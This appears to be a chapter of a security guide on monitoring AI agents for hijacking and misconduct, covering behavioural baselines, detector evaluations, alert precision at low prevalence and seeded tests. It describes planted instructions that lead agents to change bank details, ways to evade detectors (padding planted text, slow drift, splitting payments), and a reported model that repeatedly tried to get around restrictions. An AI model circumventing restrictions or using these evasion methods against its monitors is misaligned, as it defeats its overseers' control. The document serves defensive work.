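A separate baseline for every combination of model version, instructions, tool set and task would be more precise but would leave too little data for each. Three model versions, four sets of instructions, five tool sets and 20 kinds of task make 1,200 combinations. An organisation with 10,000 sessions a month would have about eight for each combination, too few for a reliable standard deviation. It is probably better to start by grouping sessions by task and tool set, and to check whether the baseline still holds when the model or instructions change.

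*Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. Nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. Yet about 72% said they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. These answers are easier to reconcile if respondents were thinking of older automation, such as an account that runs the same backup every night.

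Some agents also don't exist long enough to have a history. One security chief in the survey described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic and still not know which agent produced it. A baseline for the task avoids part of this problem, because the team can compare a new agent with earlier agents that did the same work.

### Copies as a peer group

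Organisations often run many copies of one agent, and these copies look like an ideal peer group. They share the same model, instructions and tools, so they differ much less than two accountants do. If one of 40 accounts agents suddenly starts emailing an unfamiliar address, an analyst can rule out personality and check the likely causes, which are its task, its memory and something it read.

But peer comparison only finds behaviour that differs from the group's. If all 40 agents read the same supplier notice with planted instructions, all 40 may change the supplier's bank details on the same morning, and none will stand out from its peers. Peer comparison also misses a flaw from training, since every copy has it. Human accountants might also fall for the same forged notice, but some of them would probably be suspicious or too busy to act on it.

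Hofmeyr and colleagues similarly noted that once an attacker finds a way into one ordinary computer, every computer with the same configuration is vulnerable. They thought each system should benefit from having its own definition of normal, as each person has their own immune system.

Peer comparison is therefore most useful against a hijack that reaches only one or a few agents. To detect a problem that affects the whole group, the software needs to compare the agents with something else, such as the group's behaviour last month or a different model's behaviour on the same tasks. A different model is less likely to follow the planted instructions, though the same text can work on models trained on similar data. The software could also check whether many agents suddenly start doing the same thing. If 40 agents that rarely change bank details all do so within an hour, comparing them with each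 other would miss the change, but comparing them with their past behaviour would reveal it.

### Updates and slow drift

An agent's behaviour can change overnight, whereas a person learning a new job changes over weeks. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that a model's behaviour may shift after an update, a new prompt or a new tool, even if its public name stays the same. For example, a model might make fewer factual errors but refuse more requests. If an update makes the accounts agent check every invoice twice, all 40 copies may read twice as many files the next morning and set off 40 alerts.

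When an agent is updated, it is safer for the security team to run both versions on the same tasks first, as in vetting, than to discard the old baseline and start again. If the team started again, the software would learn the new version's behaviour as normal, even if somebody had put a backdoor in the update or the new model took more dangerous shortcuts. With both versions tested, if the old one reads 20 files and the new one reads 40, the team can check why, raise the expected number to 40 and still get an alert at 1,000.

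Smaller changes happen more often. Many agents keep their instructions, skills and memories in text files, and *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) argues that an agent judged trustworthy once needs re-evaluating as these files change. The vast majority of changes are harmless, which makes the rare bad one hard to find. Rerunning the full set of tasks after every edit would be wasteful, so an organisation could rerun only the tasks that the edited file affects, and the full set only when the model changes.

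Baselines that update themselves can adjust to gradual change, but a gradual attack can shift them too. Take the agent that reads an average of 20 files on a small task, with a standard deviation of 5, and suppose the software recalculates its baseline each month from the month before. A subverted agent reads 30 files in the first month, which scores 2. The mean rises to 30, so 40 files in the second month also score 2. After a year the agent is reading 140 files, which would score 24 against the original baseline, but its monthly score has never reached a threshold of 3.

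Keeping the original baseline alongside the current one would expose this. It would also flag legitimate growth, such as a company taking on more suppliers, but an analyst needs to explain that growth only once.

Another option is to update the baseline only from days that raised no alarm. Schonlau and colleagues found that this also causes problems, because leaving out high-scoring activity lowers the average and therefore the threshold, until ordinary variation begins to look like an intrusion. In their experiment, two methods worked better with updating and two without it, so an organisation should test its update rule as carefully as its detector.

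Tools can drift as well as agents. *MCPShield* (2026) describes a check for outside servers that supply an agent's tools, in case a server behaves well at first but turns malicious after repeated use. A language model compares summaries of the server's early and recent behaviour and scores the difference from 1 to 5. The model is instructed not to treat change alone as malicious, and to give a high score only if the behaviour conflicts with the tool's description or has a risky side effect, such as reading sensitive files. That seems a sensible rule for agents too, since people will soon ignore a detector that flags every change.

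### Producing normal runs on demand

The repeated runs that testers use for vetting can also supply a baseline. An organisation can give the agent ordinary tasks in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. It can build the baseline this way before the agent starts work, and build a new one on the day of an update instead of waiting months for new records to accumulate.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends using repeated runs to measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies, with separate limits for different kinds of scenario and for what the agent has accumulated in memory. An agent with an empty memory and one with six months of notes may handle the same request differently. *Architecting AgentOps Needs CHANGE* (2026) proposes running a mirrored copy of an agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, when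 monitoring suggests that its behaviour is changing.

Hofmeyr and colleagues had already built a baseline from generated runs of ordinary software. They sent sendmail 112 artificial messages of different lengths and types and recorded more than 1.5 million system calls. Using this baseline, they detected all the intrusions and error conditions they tried. But they pointed out that generated runs can't show how many false alarms a detector will raise in real use, because the testers decide in advance what counts as normal.

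Researchers recorded lpr, a printing program, in real use at two universities. Both sites ran it on the same operating system, but at one sequence length they shared only 141 normal sequences, which were 40% of one site's sequences and 29% of the other's. A company that bought a ready-made baseline for its agents could have the same problem, since its documents and routines will differ from the vendor's.

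At one of the universities, a baseline built from 700 print jobs raised a false alarm on about one job in 100, and doubling the number of jobs halved that rate. Some of the alarms came from real faults, such as a full disk. An agent's security team could likewise start with generated runs, then watch live work for a few weeks to see which alarms are useful.

Generated runs also make it less likely that the baseline includes a hidden attack. If testers control every document the agent reads, they can be fairly sure that no outsider has planted instructions there. But controlling the documents doesn't remove a flaw in the model itself. A misaligned agent that always clears overdue items by an improper shortcut will take the shortcut in the generated runs, and the software will record it as normal. Somebody therefore has to review a sample of the runs before using them. The agent may also behave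 differently if it recognises the copied systems as a test.

### Learning permitted sequences

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of learning normal sequences to AI agents. It records tool calls instead of system calls, and it also considers what the calls contain, which Hofmeyr and colleagues ignored. It needs only an ordered log of the agent's tool calls with their inputs and results, not the agent's instructions or reasoning.

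One of their examples is a clinic agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a department. The method works as follows.

1. It collects traces of normal runs. In one, the agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the patient's description, consults orthopaedics and then consults psychiatry.
2. It sorts the tools into levels according to their order. The keyword tool is on the first level and the analysis tool on the second. Some runs consult orthopaedics before psychiatry and others do the reverse, so the departments share the third level and their order doesn't matter.
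3. It splits each run into short units that pass down the levels. The example becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry.
4. A language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurred. If patients with knee pain and arm pain both went to orthopaedics, the rule lists both symptoms.
5. It splits each new run in the same way and checks whether every unit has appeared before. If the agent consults a department before looking up any symptoms, the run fails.
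6. If the order is acceptable, a language model checks the conditions. A patient with foot pain who is sent to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check even though the sequence of tools is familiar.

Liu and colleagues generated 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for the clinic agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchasing requests. They measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 1 for a perfect detector. On the clinic runs, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 without TraceAegis and 0.965 with it. The best score on the purchasing runs was 0.936, with a different model.

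The levels contributed more than the written conditions. With DeepSeek-V3 on the clinic task, removing the levels reduced F1 from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the conditions reduced it only to 0.908. Without the levels, the language model had to summarise long runs that mixed several departments, and the rules it wrote were muddled and incomplete.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted file made the agent write its report before checking its findings. TraceAegis caught 132 of the 140 attacks (94%) that disturbed the agent's normal path. That figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how often TraceAegis would interrupt legitimate work.

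The method suits all three agents because they follow a fairly fixed procedure. An agent that researches open-ended questions may use a new sequence of actions every day, and new sequences would then trigger most of its alerts. The accounts agent is a better candidate. If it normally changes bank details only after a person has confirmed the request, a run that goes straight from an emailed invoice to a bank change would fail the check on order. But if some suppliers announce new details on their invoices, and staff have let the agent accept them, that order is familiar, and detection depends entirely on how well the conditions describe a genuine request.

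Adding new runs to TraceAegis can extend what it permits but does not remove relationships it has already learned. Liu and colleagues present this as a strength because the baseline grows consistently, but it also means that one harmful run in the history can keep harmful behaviour permitted indefinitely. An organisation should periodically rebuild the rules from reviewed runs, particularly after it removes a tool or changes a procedure.

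### When tools and settings change

A detector can also look better than it is if its designers test it on the tasks it learned from. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained detectors on basic facts about each call, such as the tool's name and the length of its response. AUROC fell from 0.898 when the test tasks also appeared in training to 0.640 when they were all new, because the detectors had partly memorised which tools went with which task. Giving them the text of the calls and responses raised AUROC on new tasks to 0.891.

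*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) describes the most thorough test of this kind so far. It covers several types of detector and two collections of agent sessions. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine, with 103 tools. AgentDojo contains recorded runs of five real models, and the main test used 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 harmless ones.

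The simplest detector used ten features of a session, such as its length and the number of different tools, but not the tools' names. A combined detector added how often the agent called each tool. A sequence model used the order of the tool calls, and other detectors used the text of the session. All of them learned from labelled examples of harmless and hijacked sessions, so they were not pure baselines, but they depended just as heavily on future sessions resembling past ones. The detectors scored each session after it had finished, and the researchers set each detector's threshold without using the test data.

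Changing the tasks made little difference in AgentDrift. All the tasks in each domain use the same tools, so a new task brought no new tools, which may explain the apparent contradiction with Zavrak. To test the effect of new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names from the detectors.

| Detector | AUROC with all tools familiar | AUROC with no tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
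| Ten features, no tool names | 0.830 | 0.830 |
| Ten features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| Sequence model trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 |

The ordinary sequence model ranked sessions better than the two simpler detectors when all the tools were familiar, but worse than both when none were. It fell behind them when roughly half of the tool calls involved tools the detectors had not seen in training. An organisation that chose the sequence model for its high score, and then connected its agents to new tools, could end up with the worst option. The sequence model's false-positive rate also rose from 4.5% to 74% when no tools were familiar, because the threshold no longer suited the scores.

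This happened because the sequence model had a slot for unknown tools, but no unknown tool appeared in training, so training never set that slot to a sensible value. When Abbasi and colleagues randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training, the model learned to work without them, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%. It still ranked sessions less accurately than the simple detector when every tool was new, so the fix prevents a collapse but doesn't replace the lost information.

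Much of the simple detector's success came from the length of the text that tools returned, which is a weakness because an attacker who plants instructions writes part of that text. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted message reduced the combined detector's recall from 77% to 3% and the sequence model's from 68% to zero. Abbasi and colleagues did not check whether the longer messages would still hijack an agent, but an attacker could easily try padding.

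Detectors transferred even less well to the other benchmark. Those trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. The same kinds of detector reached between 0.74 and 0.996 when they trained on other AgentDojo tasks, so the AgentDojo sessions were not inherently difficult. But some of those high scores came from shortcuts. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo sessions and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector could score very well by recognising the phrases without learning how a hijacked agent behaves.

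Abbasi and colleagues studied one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and the two differ in so many ways that it is unclear which difference caused the failure. A related test within AgentDojo did not consistently reproduce the change in rankings. The halfway point is therefore not a general rule, and an organisation with different tools may find the crossing elsewhere or not at all. Either way, a team should test a detector on its own agents and test it again when the agents' tools change.

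One detector, Meta's AlignmentCheck, did carry over. It prompts a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions, whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. It was not trained on either benchmark, and it does not receive the tools' output, so it couldn't use the five phrases. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo with either of two language models. That result may be inflated, because Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. If attacks were rare, most of the alarms from the version with the open model would still be false.

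AlignmentCheck needs no record of past behaviour because it compares the agent's behaviour with the request. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's declared purpose instead. It turns the organisation's policies, the description of the agent's role and the developer's configuration into a profile of the agent's purpose, its permitted tasks, tools and data, and what it must not do. If these sources conflict, the organisation's policies take priority. On more than 10,000 AgentDojo runs, a detector given this profile reached an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, 0.897 for a detector given the raw configuration and 0.843 for one given no context.

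Copty and colleagues work at Microsoft, which sells security products for agents, and their result needs repeating on agents outside AgentDojo. But a declared purpose has advantages over a statistical baseline. It is available on an agent's first day, a model update doesn't erase it, and an attacker can't shift it by changing the agent's behaviour slowly. It can also help catch a user who asks an agent to do something outside its role, which comparing the agent's actions with the user's request would miss.

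However, a stated purpose can be too vague to help. If the accounts agent's stated purpose is to keep supplier records up to date, changing a supplier's bank details fits that purpose no matter who asked for the change. The profile would need to specify that a bank change requires confirmation from a known contact. It would also need a limit on the number of files for a small task, because nobody can tell from the purpose alone that 1,000 is too many. Past runs are the best guide to what that limit should be.

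## Setting alert thresholds when real cases are rare

Comparing each session with a baseline or a stated purpose gives it a suspicion score, and someone then has to choose the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but wastes more time on harmless ones. The amount of wasted time depends heavily on prevalence, the share of sessions that are harmful, and tests of detectors rarely match the prevalence an organisation will see in practice.

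### From recall to precision

Suppose an organisation runs N sessions and a share π of them are harmful. A detector with recall R flags πRN of the πN harmful sessions. If its false-positive rate is F, it also flags (1 − π)FN of the (1 − π)N harmless ones. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The detector in the earlier example, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, had a precision of 89% only because half the sessions were harmful. Its precision falls to 7.5% if one session in 100 is harmful, and to 0.8% if one in 1,000 is.

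If one session in 1,000 is harmful, better recall barely improves precision, the share of alerts that are true. For a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 0.8% to 1.0%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to 7.4%. For half the alerts to be true at 80% recall, the detector could flag only about one harmless session in 1,250.

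Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusions in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging what an alarm means without considering how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that, on reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance, and that the rate it needs may sometimes be too low to achieve.

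### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council applied the same reasoning to employee screening in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its example, 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, take a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90. The examiners can make the test strict or lenient.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail the test | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
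| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Precision | 0.5% | 4.9% |

With the strict threshold, investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for every spy. With the lenient one, they would investigate only 41 people, but eight spies would keep their jobs and perhaps attract less suspicion than before. The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everyone without a test would be correct for 99.9%.

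The real polygraph is probably worse than this. The Council found 57 studies good enough to estimate accuracy from, and in all of them examiners asked about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Screening questions are vaguer, because the examiner doesn't know what the employee might be hiding. A determined spy may also learn to control the physical responses the machine measures.

The Council advised that, if agencies use the polygraph for screening, a failed test should trigger only a detailed investigation and never be the basis for action against an employee. It also warned that officials who trust the test too much may relax other precautions. Both points apply well to agents. A session that raises no alert is weak evidence that the agent is safe, and an organisation shouldn't give an agent wider permissions just because a month has passed without alerts.

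Even if a polygraph is inaccurate, people who believe in it may confess or decide not to apply for a sensitive job. The National Research Council found no evidence that they confess more readily to a polygraph than to an inert machine they believe is working. A detector for hijacked agents is unlikely to get much of this benefit, because an attacker who plants instructions in an invoice may be in another country and loses little if the attempt fails.

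### The PRODIGAL tests

The Council's employees were hypothetical. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS) that provided a more realistic test. One of its projects, PRODIGAL, looked for insider threats in the computer records of about 5,500 people at a real organisation, whose name remains secret. Monitoring software recorded their logins, files, emails, messages, printing and web use, about 1,000 actions per person per working day.

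Nobody knew which of these people, if any, were harming their employer. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, therefore wrote scenarios based on known insider cases and added staged actions to the records of real employees with suitable jobs. The CERT specialists who led the team didn't tell the researchers what they had added until the detectors had produced their scores. *Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) reports the first two months. The staged cases involved about 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days (one person's activity on one day).

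The best AUROC was 0.979, but a high AUROC didn't always mean that the top-ranked results were useful. Two detectors looked for the same 98 staged user-days in September 2012. One learned which combinations of activity were normal across the whole organisation, and the other looked specifically for a ringleader who recruits colleagues to steal designs.

| | General detector | Ringleader detector |
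|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.970 | 0.806 |
| Staged user-days in the top 50 | 2 | 9 |
| Staged user-days in the top 5,000 | 72 | 48 |

A team with time to examine 50 user-days a month would do better with the detector that has the much lower AUROC, because its precision in the top 50 was 18%, against 4% for the general detector. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks the whole list, most of which the team has no time to examine.

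That advantage depends on guessing the right scenario. *Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL* (Goldberg, Young and colleagues, 2017) extended the tests to 16 months, with 54 staged instances of 28 scenarios. No single detector was consistently best, and nobody could have predicted which would do well in a given month. The researchers therefore combined detectors automatically. They started with the user-days that individual detectors scored as most unusual, then built up an average from detectors whose scores broadly agreed on those user-days but otherwise differed.

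The combination had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for whichever detector turned out best each month. It usually outperformed detectors designed for the scenario in question. Young, Memory and colleagues had reported the first eight months of results in *Detecting Unknown Insider Threat Scenarios*. The average was the same over the last eight months, even though those months included 15 new scenarios.

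Analysts needed a single ranked list with at least one good lead to each plot near the top. In October 2012 the red team staged two plots, each with three employees who were stealing designs to start a company. The staged actions made up about half a per cent of each person's activity that month. Out of roughly 150,000 user-days, the best detector ranked a user-day from the first plot 17th and one from the second 13th. An analyst who read the top 17 could find a lead to each plot and then look for the other conspirators. But Goldberg and colleagues identified the best detector only after they knew which activity was staged, so a real team might have had to read much further down the list.

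The tests can't give PRODIGAL's true precision because the researchers treated all the real employees' activity as harmless, so a real thief near the top of the list would have counted as a false alarm. Senator and colleagues said in 2013 that the system was not ready for deployment. In the later test setup, loading a month's data, calculating its features and running the detectors took about 19 days. That might be fast enough for a plot that unfolds over weeks, but the accounts agent could send the money before the loading had finished.

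### Rare hijacks

Detectors for agents have the same problem when real cases are rare. Abbasi and colleagues, whose tests on unfamiliar tools and benchmarks are described in the previous section, also calculated how their detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were hijacked. These results are for AgentDrift, with only familiar tools.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
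|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten features, no tool names | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 294 | 5.4% |
| Ten features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 203 | 7.6% |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 58 | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck with an open model | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 233 | 7.3% |

Of every 1,000 sessions, 20 are hijacked, and the detector that uses ten features and tool counts catches about 15 of them. It also flags about 188 of the 980 harmless sessions, so an analyst has to dismiss about 12 false alerts for each true one. If only 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, the detector's precision would fall to 0.4%, or one true alert in 250. The sequence model would do better at that rate, but only about 1.5% of its alerts would be true.

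In a test with equal numbers of hijacked and harmless sessions, the same ten-feature detector would have a precision of 80%. Such tests are common. Abbasi and colleagues examined 11 evaluations of agent detectors and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and that no evaluation varied that share. A buyer should therefore ignore the precision in a vendor's brochure and ask for the recall and false-positive rate, which can be used in the formula to recalculate precision at a more realistic prevalence.

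A detector that raises no false alarms in testing may still raise too many in use. Among the detectors Abbasi and colleagues tested, one that read the full text of each session flagged none of 825 harmless sessions. That result is compatible with an actual false-positive rate of about 0.4%. At that rate, if 0.1% of sessions were hijacked, only about 15% of the detector's alerts would be correct. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless sessions without an alarm.

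The false-positive rate also depends on what share of an organisation's harmless sessions resemble attacks. AgentDrift's harmless sessions include ordinary ones and "hard negatives", which are difficult to tell from attacks. The ten-feature detector with tool counts flagged 11.8% of the ordinary sessions and 38.7% of the hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. The 7.6% in the table assumes that 27% of harmless sessions were hard negatives.

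The accounts agent might have mostly ordinary sessions in the first week of a month but many odd ones at the end of the financial year, when staff correct old records and chase missing documents. Precision could then fall by half or more, even if the detector and the number of attacks stayed the same. An agent that investigates fraud might produce hard negatives all year.

AlignmentCheck's results varied widely between two sets of sessions. With a commercial model instead of the open one, it flagged 3.8% of harmless sessions on AgentDojo but 31.3% on AgentDrift. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. This is another reason to test a detector on the organisation's own sessions before anyone has to respond to its alerts.

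The organisation also has to decide what counts as a false alarm. The ten-feature detector with tool counts flagged 22% of sessions in which an attack failed. The agent did no harm in those sessions, but a security team would still want to find the planted text before another agent reads it.

### When every copy turns at once

The formula needs a value for prevalence, and an average may be misleading for agents. Human insiders mostly turn against their employer one at a time, for their own reasons, so an employer would expect their number to change only slightly from year to year. Copies of an agent share weaknesses, so a backdoor trigger or a poisoned tool description could subvert nearly all of them within minutes. Prevalence might therefore stay close to zero for years and then rise to nearly 100% for a few hours.

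Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 sessions a day, and on one day in 1,000 every session is harmful. At the average prevalence of 0.1%, the formula gives a precision of 0.4% for the ten-feature detector with tool counts. No single day has that precision, because an ordinary day produces about 192 alerts, all false, and the bad day produces about 771, all true.

An analyst reading alerts one by one might dismiss the first 50 on the bad day because every earlier alert was false. The day's total number of alerts is a much better warning. If sessions were independent, the total on an ordinary day would rarely differ from 192 by more than about 25, so 771 would clearly stand out. Even if only 100 of the 1,000 sessions were harmful, the total would rise to about 250, still well outside the normal range. Ten harmful sessions would raise it only to about 198, which is within the normal variation.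 The team therefore needs one threshold for individual sessions, to catch isolated hijacks, and another for the daily number of alerts.

A jump in alerts can also have an innocent cause. New tools can make a detector flag most harmless sessions, as they did with the ordinary sequence model, and this would look much like a mass subversion. Before treating a jump as an attack, the team should check whether the agents' tools, model or workload recently changed. But a recent change isn't enough reason to dismiss the jump, since the change may have subverted the agents.

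Sharing a model also makes recall less dependable. A recall of 77% might mean that the detector has a 77% chance of catching each harmful session, so it would almost certainly catch at least one of ten. Or it might mean that the detector always catches some kinds of attack and never catches others. If an attacker found a kind it never catches, the detector could miss it in all 1,000 sessions, and the number of alerts would not rise.

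### OpenAI's thousand alerts

Nobody knows how common subverted agents are in ordinary work. OpenAI's account of monitoring its own coding agents, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), gives some idea of how often a detector raises alerts in real use. It reports that a system built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reviewed each session, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls, within 30 minutes of its end and passed suspicious sessions to people.

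Over five months the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were testing the system. That is at most about one session in 10,000, or about seven alerts a day, which a small team can investigate properly. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

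The low number helps the analysts, but it doesn't show how much the system missed. Recall depends on how many harmful sessions occurred, which OpenAI can't determine directly from the alerts. If 500 of the alerts were true, recall would be 100% with 500 harmful sessions and 5% with 10,000. Similarly, the top category may be empty because there was no scheming or because the system failed to detect it.

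OpenAI had some evidence that recall was good. The system flagged every session that employees had separately reported, as well as others. But employees tend to report misconduct that is easy to see, and those cases are likely to be easy for a monitor to catch too. The system also scored perfectly on a separate test in which an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor missed misconduct in open-ended real work.

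The system also did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly in unusual or local setups. In 10 million sessions, 0.1% would be 10,000, or ten times the number of moderate alerts. A subverted agent might also be more likely to turn up in an unusual setup than in a standard one.

A few months later, a new model showed how quickly the rate of misconduct can change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work on its own for long periods. The model repeatedly tried to get around restrictions where earlier models had usually given up, and OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built a monitor that looks at the whole session and can stop it.

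To test the new monitor, OpenAI reran the model in a small set of situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. Reusing past incidents this way is sensible, but it measures recall only for kinds of misconduct that someone had already noticed.

### Reviewing in two stages

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to have a quick detector choose sessions for a more careful review. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sessions are harmful, and the ten-feature detector with tool counts sends a reviewer about 8 harmful sessions and 1,918 harmless ones. If the reviewer correctly identifies 90% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones, about 7 true alerts and 38 false ones remain. Precision, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, rises from 0.4% to about 15%.

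The reviewer can't recover the two harmful sessions that the detector missed, so overall recall falls to 69%. At 15 minutes each, the reviews would also take about 480 hours, a month's work for three people.

An AI reviewer could do most of this work. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) lists insider-threat detection among the defences held back by the human effort they require, and argues that AI agents can examine many similar cases without getting tired. But this consistency is only useful if the reviewer's judgement is good. Planted text that fools the agent might also fool the reviewer, and would then do so every time.

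The calculation also assumes that the reviewer can easily clear the harmless sessions that confused the detector. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, and the reviewer wrongly flags 20% of those sessions instead of 2%, there would be 384 false alerts and precision would be only 1.8%. Medical screening often works because a doctor can follow a doubtful result with a more accurate test, and the National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up. For agents, the reviewer should therefore have information that the detector lacked. Asking the clerk whether anybody requested the bank change is probably more useful than running another model over the same trace.

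### Combining signals

A team can also alert only when two signals both flag a session. Suppose each signal catches 80% of harmful sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each signal alone has a precision of 1.6%. If their errors are independent, requiring both reduces the false-positive rate to 0.25% and raises precision to 20%, but lowers recall from 80% to 64%.

Real signals are rarely independent. A long session tends to open more files, use more tools and contact more addresses, so three alarms may all reflect the same large task. A new destination and the lack of a user request make a better pair, because they are less likely to have the same cause. Teams should measure how often signals occur together in harmless sessions before relying on them in combination.

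Weak signals can be valuable together. When Senator and colleagues removed 29 of their 83 features because each varied little by itself, their general detector's AUROC for September fell from 0.970 to 0.793. An analyst who watches only a few obvious signals could miss the unusual combinations that reveal an insider, but a detector that uses dozens of signals is harder to explain to the person who must act on its alerts.

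Signals may also arrive at different times. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that responding to every signal wastes effort when few users are hackers, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times. If a person is suspected of copying files over several weeks, waiting a day for more evidence may do little harm. But the accounts agent's next action may be a payment, so the organisation can wait safely only if it can hold the payment.

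### Seeding test cases

None of these remedies measures how many harmful sessions the system misses. Organisations can estimate this at least partly with seeded test cases, which are staged harmful sessions hidden among real ones. PRODIGAL's red team used them to test detection of human insiders. They are easier to produce for agents because testers can run an agent in a copy of the organisation's systems and add the trace to the monitoring queue.

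Suppose testers seed 200 hijacked sessions and the analysts correctly identify 160. Measured recall is 80%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. This figure measures the whole process, so an alert that the software raised but an analyst wrongly closed counts as a miss. If the software flagged 190 of the 200, the organisation should spend its money on analysts before it buys another detector.

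The staged sessions need to vary. In June 2013, PRODIGAL's red team staged three versions of a theft by screenshot, and the combined detector's AUROCs were 0.81, 0.93 and 0.99. Testing only one version could have given a misleading impression of the detector's accuracy. Testers also have to keep the seeded sessions out of the detector's training data, and should avoid fixed phrases like those that made the AgentDojo attacks easy to recognise.

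Seeding works best for hijacking, since testers can plant the same kinds of instructions that attackers use. It gives weaker evidence about misaligned agents, because testers have to invent the behaviour or instruct a model to imitate it, and a model with its own harmful aim might act more subtly.

Seeding test cases can also teach analysts to assume that alerts are tests. If 200 seeded cases enter a queue with five real ones, nearly every true alert an analyst sees will be staged. During the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a security test and let the run continue. Analysts should therefore treat every case as real until somebody outside the team, who holds the list of seeded sessions, tells them otherwise. Investigating seeded cases takes time away from real alerts, so the number of seeded cases has to be a compromise.

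### Matching the threshold to the harm

Many teams set a threshold by workload. If they can review 50 sessions a day, they review the 50 with the highest scores. This keeps the queue manageable, but on most days all 50 may be harmless. It can also miss most real cases when the work changes. Abbasi and colleagues moved their detectors to an unfamiliar domain and reset the thresholds to restore the usual number of alerts. At 2% prevalence, the sequence model's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

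A threshold based on possible harm makes better use of analysts' time. Reviewing a session is worthwhile when p × L > C, where p is the probability that the session is harmful, L is the loss a review would prevent and C is the cost of the review. If a review costs €20 and could stop a fraudulent payment of €40,000, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.05%, or one in 2,000. If one in 1,000 changes to bank details is fraudulent, the organisation should check them all and does not need a detector to choose among them.

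If the possible loss is only €200, p has to be above 10%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, none of the four detectors in the table of hijack results comes close at the thresholds Abbasi and colleagues used. The organisation could raise the threshold and review only the most suspicious sessions, or accept the occasional loss.

Estimating p and L is difficult. The team has to check how often sessions with a suspicion score of 0.9 turn out to be harmful, because that score doesn't mean a 90% chance of harm. The team may have very few real cases to check. Losses such as leaked medical records are hard to price. An attacker who knows the rule may split a €40,000 payment into 40 payments of €1,000, so the limit should apply to the total sent to a new account as well as to each payment.

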